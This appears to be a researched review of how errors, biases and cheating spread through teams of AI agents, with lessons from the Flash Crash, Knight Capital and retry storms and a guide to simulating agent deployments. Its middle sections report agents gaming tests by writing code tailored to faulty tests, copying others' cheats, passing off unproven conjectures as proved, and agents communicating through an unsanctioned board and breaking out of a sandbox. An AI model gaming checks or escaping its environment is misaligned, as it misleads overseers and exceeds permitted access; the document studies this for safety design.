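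In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to test teams of agents on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Teams with a higher-level agent did best, probably because that agent saw several versions of the answer and could discard a bad one. Teams of equals lost 10.5 points, which fell between the losses of the best and worst team structures. Losses also varied by task, with 22.6 points lost in programming and 4.7 in translation.

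Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They gave six GPT-3.5 agents multiple-choice questions and removed links between them step by step until only a chain remained. This reduced the effect of a planted wrong answer by up to 19 per cent. But a planted correct answer also had the least effect in the chain, and teams with a moderate number of links answered the most questions correctly.

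In *Corrupting Ties* (2026), Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues had teams of five AI agents make yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000. They replaced some answers with "yes" for every man and "no" for every woman. In a chain of Qwen3-8B agents, a biased first answer changed the second agent's decision in about 25 per cent of cases. In fully connected teams, little changed until four of the five agents had received biased answers.

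The order in which agents answer may explain much of the disagreement. In Chataigner and colleagues' fully connected teams, all five agents answered independently before seeing one another's answers, and a majority vote decided at the end. In Shen and colleagues' teams, agents answered in sequence, so a wrong early answer could influence every later agent. Extra links seem to protect a team when they bring in independent answers, but endanger it when they spread one answer before the other agents have formed their own. The models also differed, so confirming this would require an experiment that varies only the order.

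An error does more damage when all agents receive it at once than when it has to spread from one agent. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of team with three Qwen models. A factual error in the material that all agents received lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The same kind of error given to a single agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points.

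### What a checking agent can do

A checker that stops a share d of the errors reduces R to R × (1 − d). If R is 2.5, the checker has to stop more than 60 per cent of the errors to bring R below 1.

Huang and colleagues tested two kinds of checking in a chain of three programming agents. The team solved 76.2 per cent of the problems without a faulty agent and 43.3 per cent with one. With a faulty agent in the team, telling every agent to challenge the work it received raised the share solved to 70.7 per cent, and adding an agent that inspected and corrected all messages raised it to 74.4 per cent. Using both measures together raised it to 75.0 per cent, which recovered 96 per cent of the loss caused by the faulty agent.

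The reviewers in the frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested did much worse. One likely reason is that a programming error contradicts the task, while nothing in an agent's context contradicts a plausible notice about a data source. Xie and colleagues therefore added a program that splits every message into single claims and checks each against claims it has already confirmed. The program blocks claims that contradict the confirmed ones and can look up evidence for uncertain claims. It kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs.

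Agents can also be too trusting of what others say about their work. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that noticed a bug in some code but accepted the same faulty code once it had a comment saying the bug had been fixed.

### When cheating spreads

A cheat can spread more easily than an honest mistake because it appears to work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round. Vaid set the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. The agents received programming tasks in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Vaid told them to report such a problem, forbade them to write code tailored to the tests, and counted an agent as cheating if it wrote such code anyway.

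Seven per cent of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. A third of the agents in these teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, so nobody had to plant the first cheat. Vaid traced the first-round cheating mainly to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

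Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from cheating. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Rejection removes the sign that cheating is allowed, but agents can still learn from the rejected cheat how to pass a test that every honest solution fails. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help more.

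Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one marked as accepted in the record.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds.

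Most of the early cheats cannot have been copied from the planted cheater. Only six agents could see its code, but 11 per cent of the 191 unplanted agents in a network, or about 21, cheated early on. Some may have cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail, which raised cheating from 0 to 14 per cent in a separate experiment. The problem also mattered, since none of 3,055 submissions on a second problem was a cheat. The gap between 44 and 2 per cent may therefore partly reflect which problem a network was working on. The team experiments are better evidence of copying, because Vaid changed only what the record showed.

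Models differed greatly in how they responded to other agents' cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they learned to manipulate the testing program, then showed those models' code to other models as examples. The earlier Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 52 per cent of its submissions after seeing three examples and in 85 per cent after seeing ten. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1 per cent.

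Hu and colleagues then let each agent's passing code serve as examples for the next, so that the original cheater was no longer involved. Under the assumptions of their theory, each step multiplies a small share of cheats by roughly

R = number of examples × chance of copying a single cheat ÷ chance of solving the task honestly

With five examples and a 10 per cent chance of copying, R is 0.63 on tasks that agents solve honestly 80 per cent of the time and 1.67 on tasks they solve honestly 30 per cent of the time. Cheats therefore spread best where honest solutions are scarce. This matches the experiments, in which honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across all tasks, but cheating persisted in several chains on hard tasks. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one kind of cheat became more common along the chain, and the comments justifying it grew more persuasive.

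Ideas seem to spread less well when each new agent has to be persuaded. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) instructed one of six coding agents to spread an ideology, such as devotion to whales or the supremacy of AI. The ideology often caught on when this agent could message all the others, but usually stalled when it had to pass through a single intermediary. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune to the ideology.

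The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent in a Google DeepMind research swarm discovered on its own how to make unproven conjectures pass as proved. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them while looking for good techniques. It is hard to tell how much of the cheating in such cases comes from contact between agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents in a similar incident would probably have found the others' messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

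### A push and a message

An error passing down a chain of agents looks a little like a push passing through a row of people, but a push needs contact and uses up energy. Someone who falls against two neighbours divides the force between them, and most pushes in the laboratory rows faded. By contrast, an agent that messages 200 others gives each a complete copy and keeps the original.

Niu and colleagues also calculated R for the case where each sender divides a fixed amount of influence among its recipients, which is closer to a push in a crowd. R then no longer depends on the number of links. Limiting how many messages an agent may send could have this effect, but a shared file has no such limit.

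Errors can also last longer than a crush, which needs people to keep pressing. A wrong figure in a shared file can mislead an agent that opens it months later. Agents can also alter what they receive by adding a justification, as in the chains of Hu and colleagues, or they may reject the message. In the experiments of Chataigner and colleagues, one Gemma model even moved away from the planted bias in chains, whereas people in a crowd do not respond to a push by moving towards it.

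### Does an epidemic model fit better?

An epidemic model is the better choice for errors that spread by copying. It allows one source to produce many copies, and it can include both corrections and warnings, with warnings acting like a vaccine. It also explains why it is dangerous for an error to start in a well-connected central agent.

Xie and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to the spread of their planted error, and its curves followed the data closely. This direct evidence for the model's equations is weaker than it looks, because the researchers estimated the chance of transmission separately for each network shape, from 0.37 per link in a decentralised team to 0.92 in a layered one. The fit therefore doesn't show that the model can predict how errors spread in a new shape. The estimated rate of recovery was also close to zero, so almost any chance of transmission would have put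 the team above the threshold.

Epidemic models of this kind usually assume that each exposure has its own independent chance of causing an infection. Vaid's results allow a rough test of this assumption. Among agents running GPT-5.6 Terra, 17 per cent cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 58 per cent cheated when it contained one. The first cheat therefore roughly halved the share that stayed honest, from 83 to 42 per cent. If each further cheat also halved it, about 89 per cent would cheat after seeing three, but only 68 per cent did. Some agents, or agents on some problems, apparently resist cheating however often they see it. A model with independent exposures would overestimate how far cheating spreads among these agents.

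The opposite mistake is possible when agents follow a visible majority, because a second or third exposure can matter more than the first. An epidemic model also needs a term for shared faults, which arise without contact between agents, like illnesses from a contaminated well.

Researchers can instead measure how each agent responds to errors, without assuming what form the response takes. Yu and colleagues ran each team with and without a planted error and estimated how strongly changes in each agent's input affected its output. They then combined these estimates along the team's workflow. For example, if one agent passes on 60 per cent of an error and the next passes on half of what it receives, 30 per cent reaches the end. The correlation between predicted and measured effects on new questions was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a prediction that ignored the steps in between. The method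 ranked the effects better than it estimated their size, so it can help a designer choose between two workflows but cannot reliably predict how much damage an error would do in either.

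## What failures of deployed automated systems show

Automated systems failed together in ordinary use long before language-model agents existed. Unlike the experiments with small groups of AI agents, these failures happened at full scale and with real money at stake, but nobody can rerun them with one thing changed. Most of the programs involved also followed fixed rules. The cases are therefore a better guide to how a collective failure starts and stops than to how often AI agents will cause one.

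### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated and released their findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Their summary, which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted in edited form, describes two shortages of buyers, first in one futures contract and then in individual shares.

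The contract was the E-Mini, whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. News about European debt had already unsettled the market. By 2:30 p.m., the value of waiting buy orders for E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
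| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have just bought, and the price falls by about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, many with one another, and the price falls by another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange halts E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
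| About 2:51 | The selling program stops |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at normal prices |

The company had set its program to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to trade very fast and seldom hold more than three or four thousand contracts. They soon sold again, often to one another. These sales counted as volume, so the program sold faster even though few lasting buyers had appeared. In the 14 seconds before the halt, high-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9 per cent rule, the program was due to sell about 2,400 more contracts because of that trading. It finished in about 20 minutes. For an earlier order of similar size, the same company had combined manual trading with programs that took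 account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

This first stage was an overload. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts, while those increasing theirs bought only about 50,000. The program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. Without it, sales would have been slightly lower than purchases if everyone else had behaved the same way. The program made the overload worse because it used trading volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. Walkers in Kirchner and Schadschneider's grid model made a similar mistake when they followed traces left by people stuck in a jam.

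There is less support for describing the Flash Crash as herding. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of individual trades from the day of the crash and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. That pattern was harmless on ordinary days but apparently became harmful once buyers were scarce.

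The second stage began at about 2:45, when the fall in prices triggered automatic pauses in many firms' trading systems. Each pause was sensible, because it gave staff time to check whether the prices were real. But many firms paused at once, and a significant number then withdrew from the market. Sell orders kept arriving, including orders from small investors that became active only when a price fell far enough. Some of these could be filled only at placeholder quotes, which firms post to satisfy a rule and never expect to trade at. Some shares traded for as little as one cent, and others for as much as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. The withdrawal was closest to a shared fault, because similar rules at different firms reacted to the same prices without any firm copying another.

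Unlike the separate withdrawals, the exchange's halt stopped buyers and sellers together. Within five seconds, the pressure to sell had eased and more buyers had appeared. The recovery did not depend on removing the original seller, whose program ran for another five minutes while prices rose. This suggests that one brief stop for everybody can be safer than many separate withdrawals, which in this case removed buyers and left the sellers. However, a single event cannot prove that the price would have kept falling without the halt.

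The inquiry may not have found every cause. Encyclopedia.pub reports that in April 2015 the US Department of Justice charged the trader Navinder Sarao with 22 criminal counts, including fraud and market manipulation. It also describes the rules introduced after 2010 as inadequate in another flash crash, on 24 August 2015.

### One firm without a herd

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost over $460 million in 2012 because of a fault in its own software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July, Knight installed new code, which reused a switch that had once turned on an old function. A technician didn't install the code on one of the program's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

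The old function was still on that server, though Knight had stopped using it in 2003. It no longer worked properly because in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares already traded, without retesting the function. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders for shares that the customers had already received. Within about 45 minutes, it had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second.

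Knight's trading can explain this failure without any other firm having copied it or made the same mistake. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. A simulation that added trading firms one by one to find a dangerous number would have missed this failure, because one firm was enough to cause it.

The fault did spread inside Knight when staff tried to repair it. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there as well. The same could happen to an operator who returns a whole group of AI agents to an earlier version before knowing which version is faulty.

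Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that named the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have averted the event. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

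### Retry storms

Among failures of deployed systems, retry storms most closely resemble the impatience feedback in crowd models. When an online service does not answer in time, the program that sent the request usually sends it again. Resending helps after a brief network fault, but it adds work when the service is already too slow.

Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 90. Each sender waits two seconds for an answer and then tries again, up to three times. The service takes requests in order of arrival and cannot tell which senders have given up. Now a fault halves its capacity to 50. The queue grows by 40 requests a second, and after 2.5 seconds it holds 100 requests, which is two seconds of work. From then on, answers arrive too late. As the first, second and third retries join the new requests, the load rises from 90 to 180, then 270, and finally

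90 × (1 + 3) = 360 requests a second

Engineers then repair the fault, and capacity returns to 100. The load is still 360, so the queue keeps growing and the service spends all its time on answers that nobody is waiting for. To shorten the queue, operators must get the load below 100. As long as every request arrives four times, they must admit fewer than 25 new requests a second, which means turning away almost three quarters of normal traffic. Once the queue is short again, the retries stop and the service can handle the normal 90 requests a second.

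This service can be either healthy or overloaded at any load between 25 and 100 new requests a second, depending on what happened earlier. It shows the same hysteresis as the groups of agents that kept an opinion after the pressure behind it had gone. The cause here is wasted work, which has the same role as friction at a crowded door.

Engineers call such an outage a metastable failure, meaning that the overload continues after its trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021) introduced a common framework for these failures, which had previously gone by many names. For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues went through hundreds of public incident reports and described 22 cases at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. At Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, metastable failures caused at least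 4 of 15 major outages in a decade.

One of those outages, on 7 December 2021, lasted more than nine hours and disrupted airlines, payment systems and home appliances. An undetected software bug caused a surge in load, and retries kept the load high. Engineers ended the outage by redistributing requests and turning some away. Reducing the load in ways like these was part of the remedy in over half of the cases.

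Operators often accept this risk because it saves money. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90 per cent of requests, so the service can handle 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database. Whether the service then recovers depends on how close it was to its limit and on the size and duration of the fault.

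Overload can also persist without retries. At Twitter, garbage collection (clearing memory a program no longer needs) reduced capacity and kept it low. Other outages spread from server to server because each failed server left more work for the rest.

The 22 cases do not show how common metastable failures are, because Huang and colleagues looked for reports that fitted the pattern. They also used their own judgement where details were missing, and marked some cases as only plausible. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud provider, states that existing safeguards prevent or limit the vast majority of failures and that metastable failures are rare. Those that do occur tend to be long. The most common duration among the 22 cases was 4 to 10 hours, and one outage lasted over three days.

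AI agents could make retry storms larger by adding a second layer of retries. If the software an agent uses sends each request up to four times, and the agent tries the whole step up to four times, one task can produce 16 requests. At 90 tasks a second, that is up to 1,440 requests a second instead of 360.

### A simulated crash with language-model traders

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* simulated a flash crash caused by language models, which no regulator has had to explain in a real market. Its agents traded according to answers three language models had given when shown a series of market situations. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. Other simulated traders bought whenever the price fell below the share's true value of $100.

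A large outside sale, modelled on the one in 2010, pushed the price down by 9.2 per cent when no AI agents were present. With 400 agents that followed the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash, the average fall was 17.3 per cent. DeepSeek often sold when the price had dropped sharply and its shares were worth less than it had paid for them. Each sale lowered the price further and brought other agents closer to selling.

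This cascade worked entirely through the price, since no agent could see what another had chosen. It shows that agents that ignore one another can still deepen a crash if they react to falling prices in the same way. It is therefore only partly reassuring that the traders in the Federal Reserve experiments relied on their own signals and hardly herded.

The result depends heavily on the model. With 400 agents based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, the fall was 10.8 per cent. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna made no difference, because Luna did not trade on price changes alone. For the DeepSeek agents, the researchers also varied the conditions:

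| Conditions in the simulation | Average deepest fall |
|---|---|
| No AI agents | 9.2% |
| 400 agents that decide every four minutes | 17.3% |
| The same, but deciding every minute | 35.9% |
| Each agent decides at its own interval of 1 to 10 minutes | 13.3% |
| A mix of the three models | 12.8% |
| Trading pauses like those of US exchanges | 12.9% |
| An automatic freeze on orders, and loss limits outside the model | 9.2% |

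Different intervals and a mix of models helped, but only the controls outside the language model removed the agents' effect completely. The loss limit that worked stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3 per cent. When the limit instead made the agent sell its shares at that point, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each round of forced sales pushed more agents over their limits.

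The 17.3 per cent comes from a simplified market and is not a forecast. It is based on only nine DeepSeek answers for each market situation, although resampling them gave results between 15.8 and 18.1 per cent. A larger uncertainty is how other traders would behave, since the simulated ones bought by a fixed rule and never withdrew, whereas firms did withdraw in 2010. The simulated market was also small, about the size of the market for a thinly traded share. In further tests with a false headline, it took roughly ten times as many agents to crash a market ten times as deep.

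Those tests had a real precedent in 2013, when hackers posted a false report from the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, US shares lost $136 billion within minutes because automated systems made the same mistake of acting on one unverified message. When the researchers showed the models that message with "Barack Obama" changed to "the President", DeepSeek and Gemini sold in nearly all their answers, while Luna usually held and asked for confirmation. With the original name, Gemini sold only 28 per cent of the time, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the message a hoax. A famous incident can therefore be a poor test, because a model may recognise the story without being better at judging a new one.

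In the simulation, 100 DeepSeek agents that received a false headline caused a crash of at least 5 per cent in 2 per cent of runs. With 200 such agents, this happened in 92 per cent of runs, and with 300, in every run. Trading pauses like those of US exchanges never started in the runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the orders arrived over four minutes and the average price that the pause rule used as its reference fell along with the market.

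### Incidents involving several AI agents

AI agents already trade with real money. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that the online broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for such agents by September 2026. But there are few public reports of AI agents failing together, in finance or elsewhere. Most reports of misbehaving agents concern one agent that did something its operator had not authorised. Such a case is evidence of a collective failure only if other agents copied the action, relied on its result or had the same fault.

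The Google DeepMind research swarm does meet this condition. Misconduct spread as agents adopted one agent's method of passing off unproven conjectures as proved, but this happened in a research project, not a service with customers.

Live trading contests are harder to interpret. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey from November 2026, describes one in which six leading models traded cryptocurrency contracts with real money, and most lost money. The losing models may have reasoned alike or made separate mistakes in the same difficult market.

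Economists have a measure that would be a first step towards telling these apart. For one share in one period, the herding measure of Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny is

herding = |share of traders buying this stock − average share buying across all stocks| − gap expected by chance

If 80 of 100 agents trading a stock are buying it, and half of all trades elsewhere are purchases, the gap between the two proportions is 0.30. Subtracting the gap of about 0.04 that chance alone would produce gives a measure of 0.26. A high value shows that agents traded in the same direction, but not whether they copied one another, read the same news or ran the same model. The survey found no study that applied such a measure to live trading by AI agents.

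One reason is that each firm has records of only its own agents, while herding between firms is visible only in the combined records of many. Kirilenko and colleagues could reconstruct the Flash Crash because they had records of every trade in the E-Mini market. Comparable records for AI agents would also need to include each agent's model version, its instructions and the information it had received. According to the survey, none of the studies it reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct even one decision.

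Even with full records, the cause of a failure might remain unclear. The survey cites a test on failed runs of multi-agent systems in which the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2 per cent. Researchers have paid less attention to ordinary faults, such as an outage or a supplier's update to a model, than to deliberate attacks.

Incident reporting can hide a collective failure. Suppose an update makes a model misread a certain kind of invoice, and 50 companies whose agents use that model each report a wrong payment. A register that lists incidents by company would show 50 failures of single agents. Someone would have to compare the dates and model versions to discover that the failures had the same cause.

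## How to build, test and use a simulation of an AI agent deployment

A company can use the crowd engineers' method to look for collective failures before it deploys a group of agents. The small example below illustrates the steps with invented figures.

A company runs 100 purchasing agents, one per site, and all of them buy through one supplier's interface. In each ten-minute round, every agent decides whether to place a rush order or wait. A shared log lists the agents that placed rush orders in the previous round. The interface accepts up to 60 rush orders per round. The company wants to know whether a false alarm about shortages could start a rush that continues after someone corrects the false alarm.

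### Measuring one agent

The first step needs only one agent. The engineer gives it its normal instructions and stock data, changes nothing but the log, and repeats the question several hundred times for each version:

| Rush orders in the log | Chance that the agent places one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 30 | 8% |
| 50 | 31% |
| 70 | 69% |
| 90 | 92% |

These answers fit the conformity curve from the opinion experiments, with a conformity strength β of 2 and a bias h of 0.2 towards waiting. If the log lists 70 rush orders, about 69 agents place one in the next round, and the rush slowly shrinks. If it lists 90, about 92 agents do, and the rush grows. The tipping point is about 72 rush orders. Below it, the group returns to roughly one rush order per round, and above it, the group settles at about 94.

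Near 70, an error of 2 percentage points in the measured chance moves the tipping point by about 3 agents, so the engineer should repeat the question most often there. Force-based crowd models have a similar weakness. Chatagnon and colleagues note that small changes in the models' interaction constants can lead to very different outcomes.

The company must also test the same agent it will deploy. Reid and colleagues write that anyone who rewords a prompt or adds a tool is effectively testing a different agent. They suggest rewording the prompt without changing its meaning, to see whether the group's behaviour depends on such details.

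### Mapping who reads whom

The next step is to list whose output each agent reads. Here every agent reads the same log, but most deployments are more complicated. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proposes a risk score for each agent that adds up the influence of all the others on it, and treats agents with high scores as hubs that absorb claims and pass them on. The score counts only incoming influence. An agent that reads one source and writes for 99 others would score low, so the engineer should add up outgoing influence too.

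The map can also be wrong. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) describes a test in which 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work individually but exchanged 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. A simulation based on the intended map would have contained no links between the agents. Engineers therefore need to compare the map with records of what the agents actually read and write.

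### Adding capacity and retries

The purchasing software sends a rejected order again up to three times in the same round. If 65 agents order, 60 succeed and the other 5 try four times each, which makes 80 attempts. Whether this matters depends on what the log counts:

| What the log counts | Agents that must order at once to start a lasting rush |
|---|---|
| Agents that tried to order | about 72 |
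| Every attempt, including retries | about 62 |
| Completed orders | no number is enough |

In the second case, agents that count each entry as a separate buyer overestimate the size of the crowd. Testing copying alone or the retry rule alone would not reveal the lower threshold. In the third case, the log never lists more than 60 orders. At that level only half the agents order, then about 31, then 9, and the rush ends. This protection depends on the supplier's capacity. If the supplier later raised that capacity to 80, the log could list enough orders to keep a rush going.

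### Adding shared faults

A simulation can easily treat a shared fault as many separate ones. Suppose each agent misreads notices about shortages half the time. If the program draws a random number for each agent, about half of them misread a given notice, and a lasting rush almost never follows. But if the notice's wording causes the misreading and all the agents run the same model, they may all misread the same notices. The program should then make one draw for the whole group, and a rush follows half the time. Testing a single agent gives a 50 per cent error rate in both cases, so the engineer has to show the same notices to many copies and measure how strongly their errors are correlated.

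A fault that lasts needs fewer agents than a brief one. Suppose an update leaves some agents placing a rush order every round, whatever the log contains. De Marzo and colleagues studied such "stubborn" agents and derived the number that tips the rest. Let z be the number of stubborn agents divided by the number of normal ones, and let m be the majority for waiting among all of them. The group settles where

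m = tanh β(m + h) − z(1 + m)

and the waiting state disappears when z reaches

z = β[1 − tanh² β(m + h)] − 1

For β = 2 and h = 0.2, the two equations give m = 0.11 and z = 0.40. This value of z means 40 stubborn agents for every 100 normal ones, or 29 in a group of 100. A false notice that works for only one round has to reach about 72 agents to start a rush, but a lasting fault in 29 is enough. The rush continues even after engineers repair all 29.

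### Running trials and locating thresholds

Each agent's decision is partly random, so two runs with the same settings can end differently. A lasting rush follows in about 3 per cent of runs when 65 agents order at once, and in about 95 per cent when 78 do. A threshold of 72 is the middle of this range, so a company that wants to avoid rushes should base its plans on the lower end.

The engineer then changes one setting at a time, including the number of agents. In an article by Quadir, the physicist Andrea Baronchelli, senior author of the study of group size by Flint and colleagues, advises testers to try a range of sizes because a group's behaviour can change qualitatively with size. For the purchasing agents, a full rush exceeds the supplier's capacity only with more than about 64 agents. In a trial with 50, the agents could get stuck in a rush without the supplier rejecting any orders.

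A population of agents can also change abruptly when the share of agents instructed to hold or reject a particular value passes a threshold. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated communities of 25 agents that worked in three shared factories and had to consume resources every day to survive. The change came when about 25 per cent of agents were instructed to reject benevolence, or when about 75 per cent were instructed to emphasise power. These thresholds are approximate because the researchers tested only five levels, 25 percentage points apart. A second round of trials between the levels on either side of a jump would give a more precise estimate.

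### Testing the prediction

A simulation can easily reproduce the data used to build it, so it should also be tested on new data. The purchasing model is built from the answers of single agents, so a fair test is to run the whole group. The engineer first writes down a prediction, such as a lasting rush in 3 per cent of runs after 65 orders and in 95 per cent after 78. Then 100 real agents make their decisions in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the deployment. The test should use stock data from different weeks, because a curve that fits only one week's data is of little use. If the predictions fail, the model probably lacks something, such as the agents' memory of earlier rounds.

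De Marzo and colleagues tested their theory in a hysteresis experiment, where they applied outside pressure by adding up to 30 stubborn agents to 50 normal ones. The observed tipping points clustered around the predicted ones, with some scatter. In a separate run, 35 stubborn agents changed a group's opinion permanently. On another topic, even 225 changed it only until the researchers removed them. All these groups consisted of copies of one model. Quadir reports that mixed models and realistic networks are still a next step for research on group size.

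Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simple simulations to a sandbox, then to a small pilot, and finally to full deployment with monitoring. Conflicting results from two stages are a reason to investigate before going further. They also warn that a pilot can look safer than the full deployment because people supervise it more closely.

### Updates, mixed groups and rare events

A model update can make the analysis obsolete. If it raises the purchasing agents' conformity strength from 2 to 3, the tipping point falls from 72 agents to 65. If it lowers the strength to 1.5, a lasting rush becomes impossible. Checking the response table requires only one agent, so a company can do it after every update and repeat the group trials when the table has changed.

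The simulation should give each type of agent its own measured curve, because averaging a mixed group can predict a lasting rush that the real group can't produce. Suppose half the agents have a bias of 0.6 towards waiting and the other half have a bias of 0.2 towards ordering. Their average bias is still 0.2 towards waiting, and a simulation with 100 average agents predicts a lasting rush above 72. In the real mixture, no lasting rush is possible, because too many of the cautious agents keep waiting even when nearly everyone else orders.

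The frequency of rare failures is harder to estimate. If 300 simulated working days pass without a rush, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent of days, or two or three rushes a year, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Reid and colleagues advise causing the trouble deliberately rather than relying on many runs under normal conditions. The engineer can inject false notices into the simulation, measure the share that leads to a rush, and multiply that share by how often false notices occur, as estimated from past records.

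Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less trustworthy. With a factor of 5, a rate of 1 per cent becomes 5 per cent. If 300 runs produce no failures, multiplying the simulated rate of zero has no effect, so the factor should be applied to the upper limit of 1 per cent instead. No factor, however large, can correct for a cause of failure that the simulation leaves out.

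### Rehearsing the failure

An engineer can run the AI agents themselves against a copy of the supplier's interface, push them until they fail, and then restore everything. The engineer can also rerun the test with one rule changed, which the investigators of the Flash Crash could not do. Crowd researchers cannot stage a crush with volunteers, and Chatagnon and colleagues write that the triggers of many crowd accidents remain unclear.

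A rehearsal can also measure the harm outside the group. Reid and colleagues propose doing this for their hypothetical case of the misread sales forecast. They would inject the single wrong figure into a sandbox, add up the cost of the unnecessary materials, overtime and transport, and time how long a human manager takes to trace the problem to its source.

A sandbox may lack the delays and odd replies of the real interface, and Reid and colleagues note that more detailed simulations are harder to match to a particular deployment. Agents can also escape from a sandbox. According to Davenport, about 700 of the 1,200 OpenAI agents later broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Engineers who provoke failures need to secure the test environment at least as well as the deployment.

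### The crowd manager's tools

Once a simulation has located a threshold, the company needs ways to stay below it. Each of the usual tools of crowd management has a counterpart:

| Crowd management | Counterpart for AI agents | Evidence with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Density limit | Cap on simultaneous actions | Order freezes and loss limits removed the agents' effect in a simulated market |
| Metered entry | Staggered timing | Different decision intervals reduced the fall in that market |
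| Separated flows | Partitions | Indirect and mixed, from tests of different network shapes |
| Live monitoring | Alarms on agreement or slow recovery | Researchers have measured the signals, but their use as live alarms is still a proposal |

A density limit keeps a crowd well below the critical density, which was about 4 people per square metre in Pamplona. For the purchasing agents, a program outside the language models could cap accepted rush orders at 50 per round, leaving some of the supplier's capacity free. A cap should stop an action without triggering another one. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a loss limit forced agents to sell and deepened the crash.

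Metered entry spreads arrivals over time. If half the purchasing agents decide in one round and the other half in the next, even a full rush produces only about 47 orders per round, which the interface can handle. However, an urgent order may have to wait ten minutes. The second half may also copy the first, as agents in the song experiment followed the earliest choices, so the log should stay unchanged until both halves have decided.

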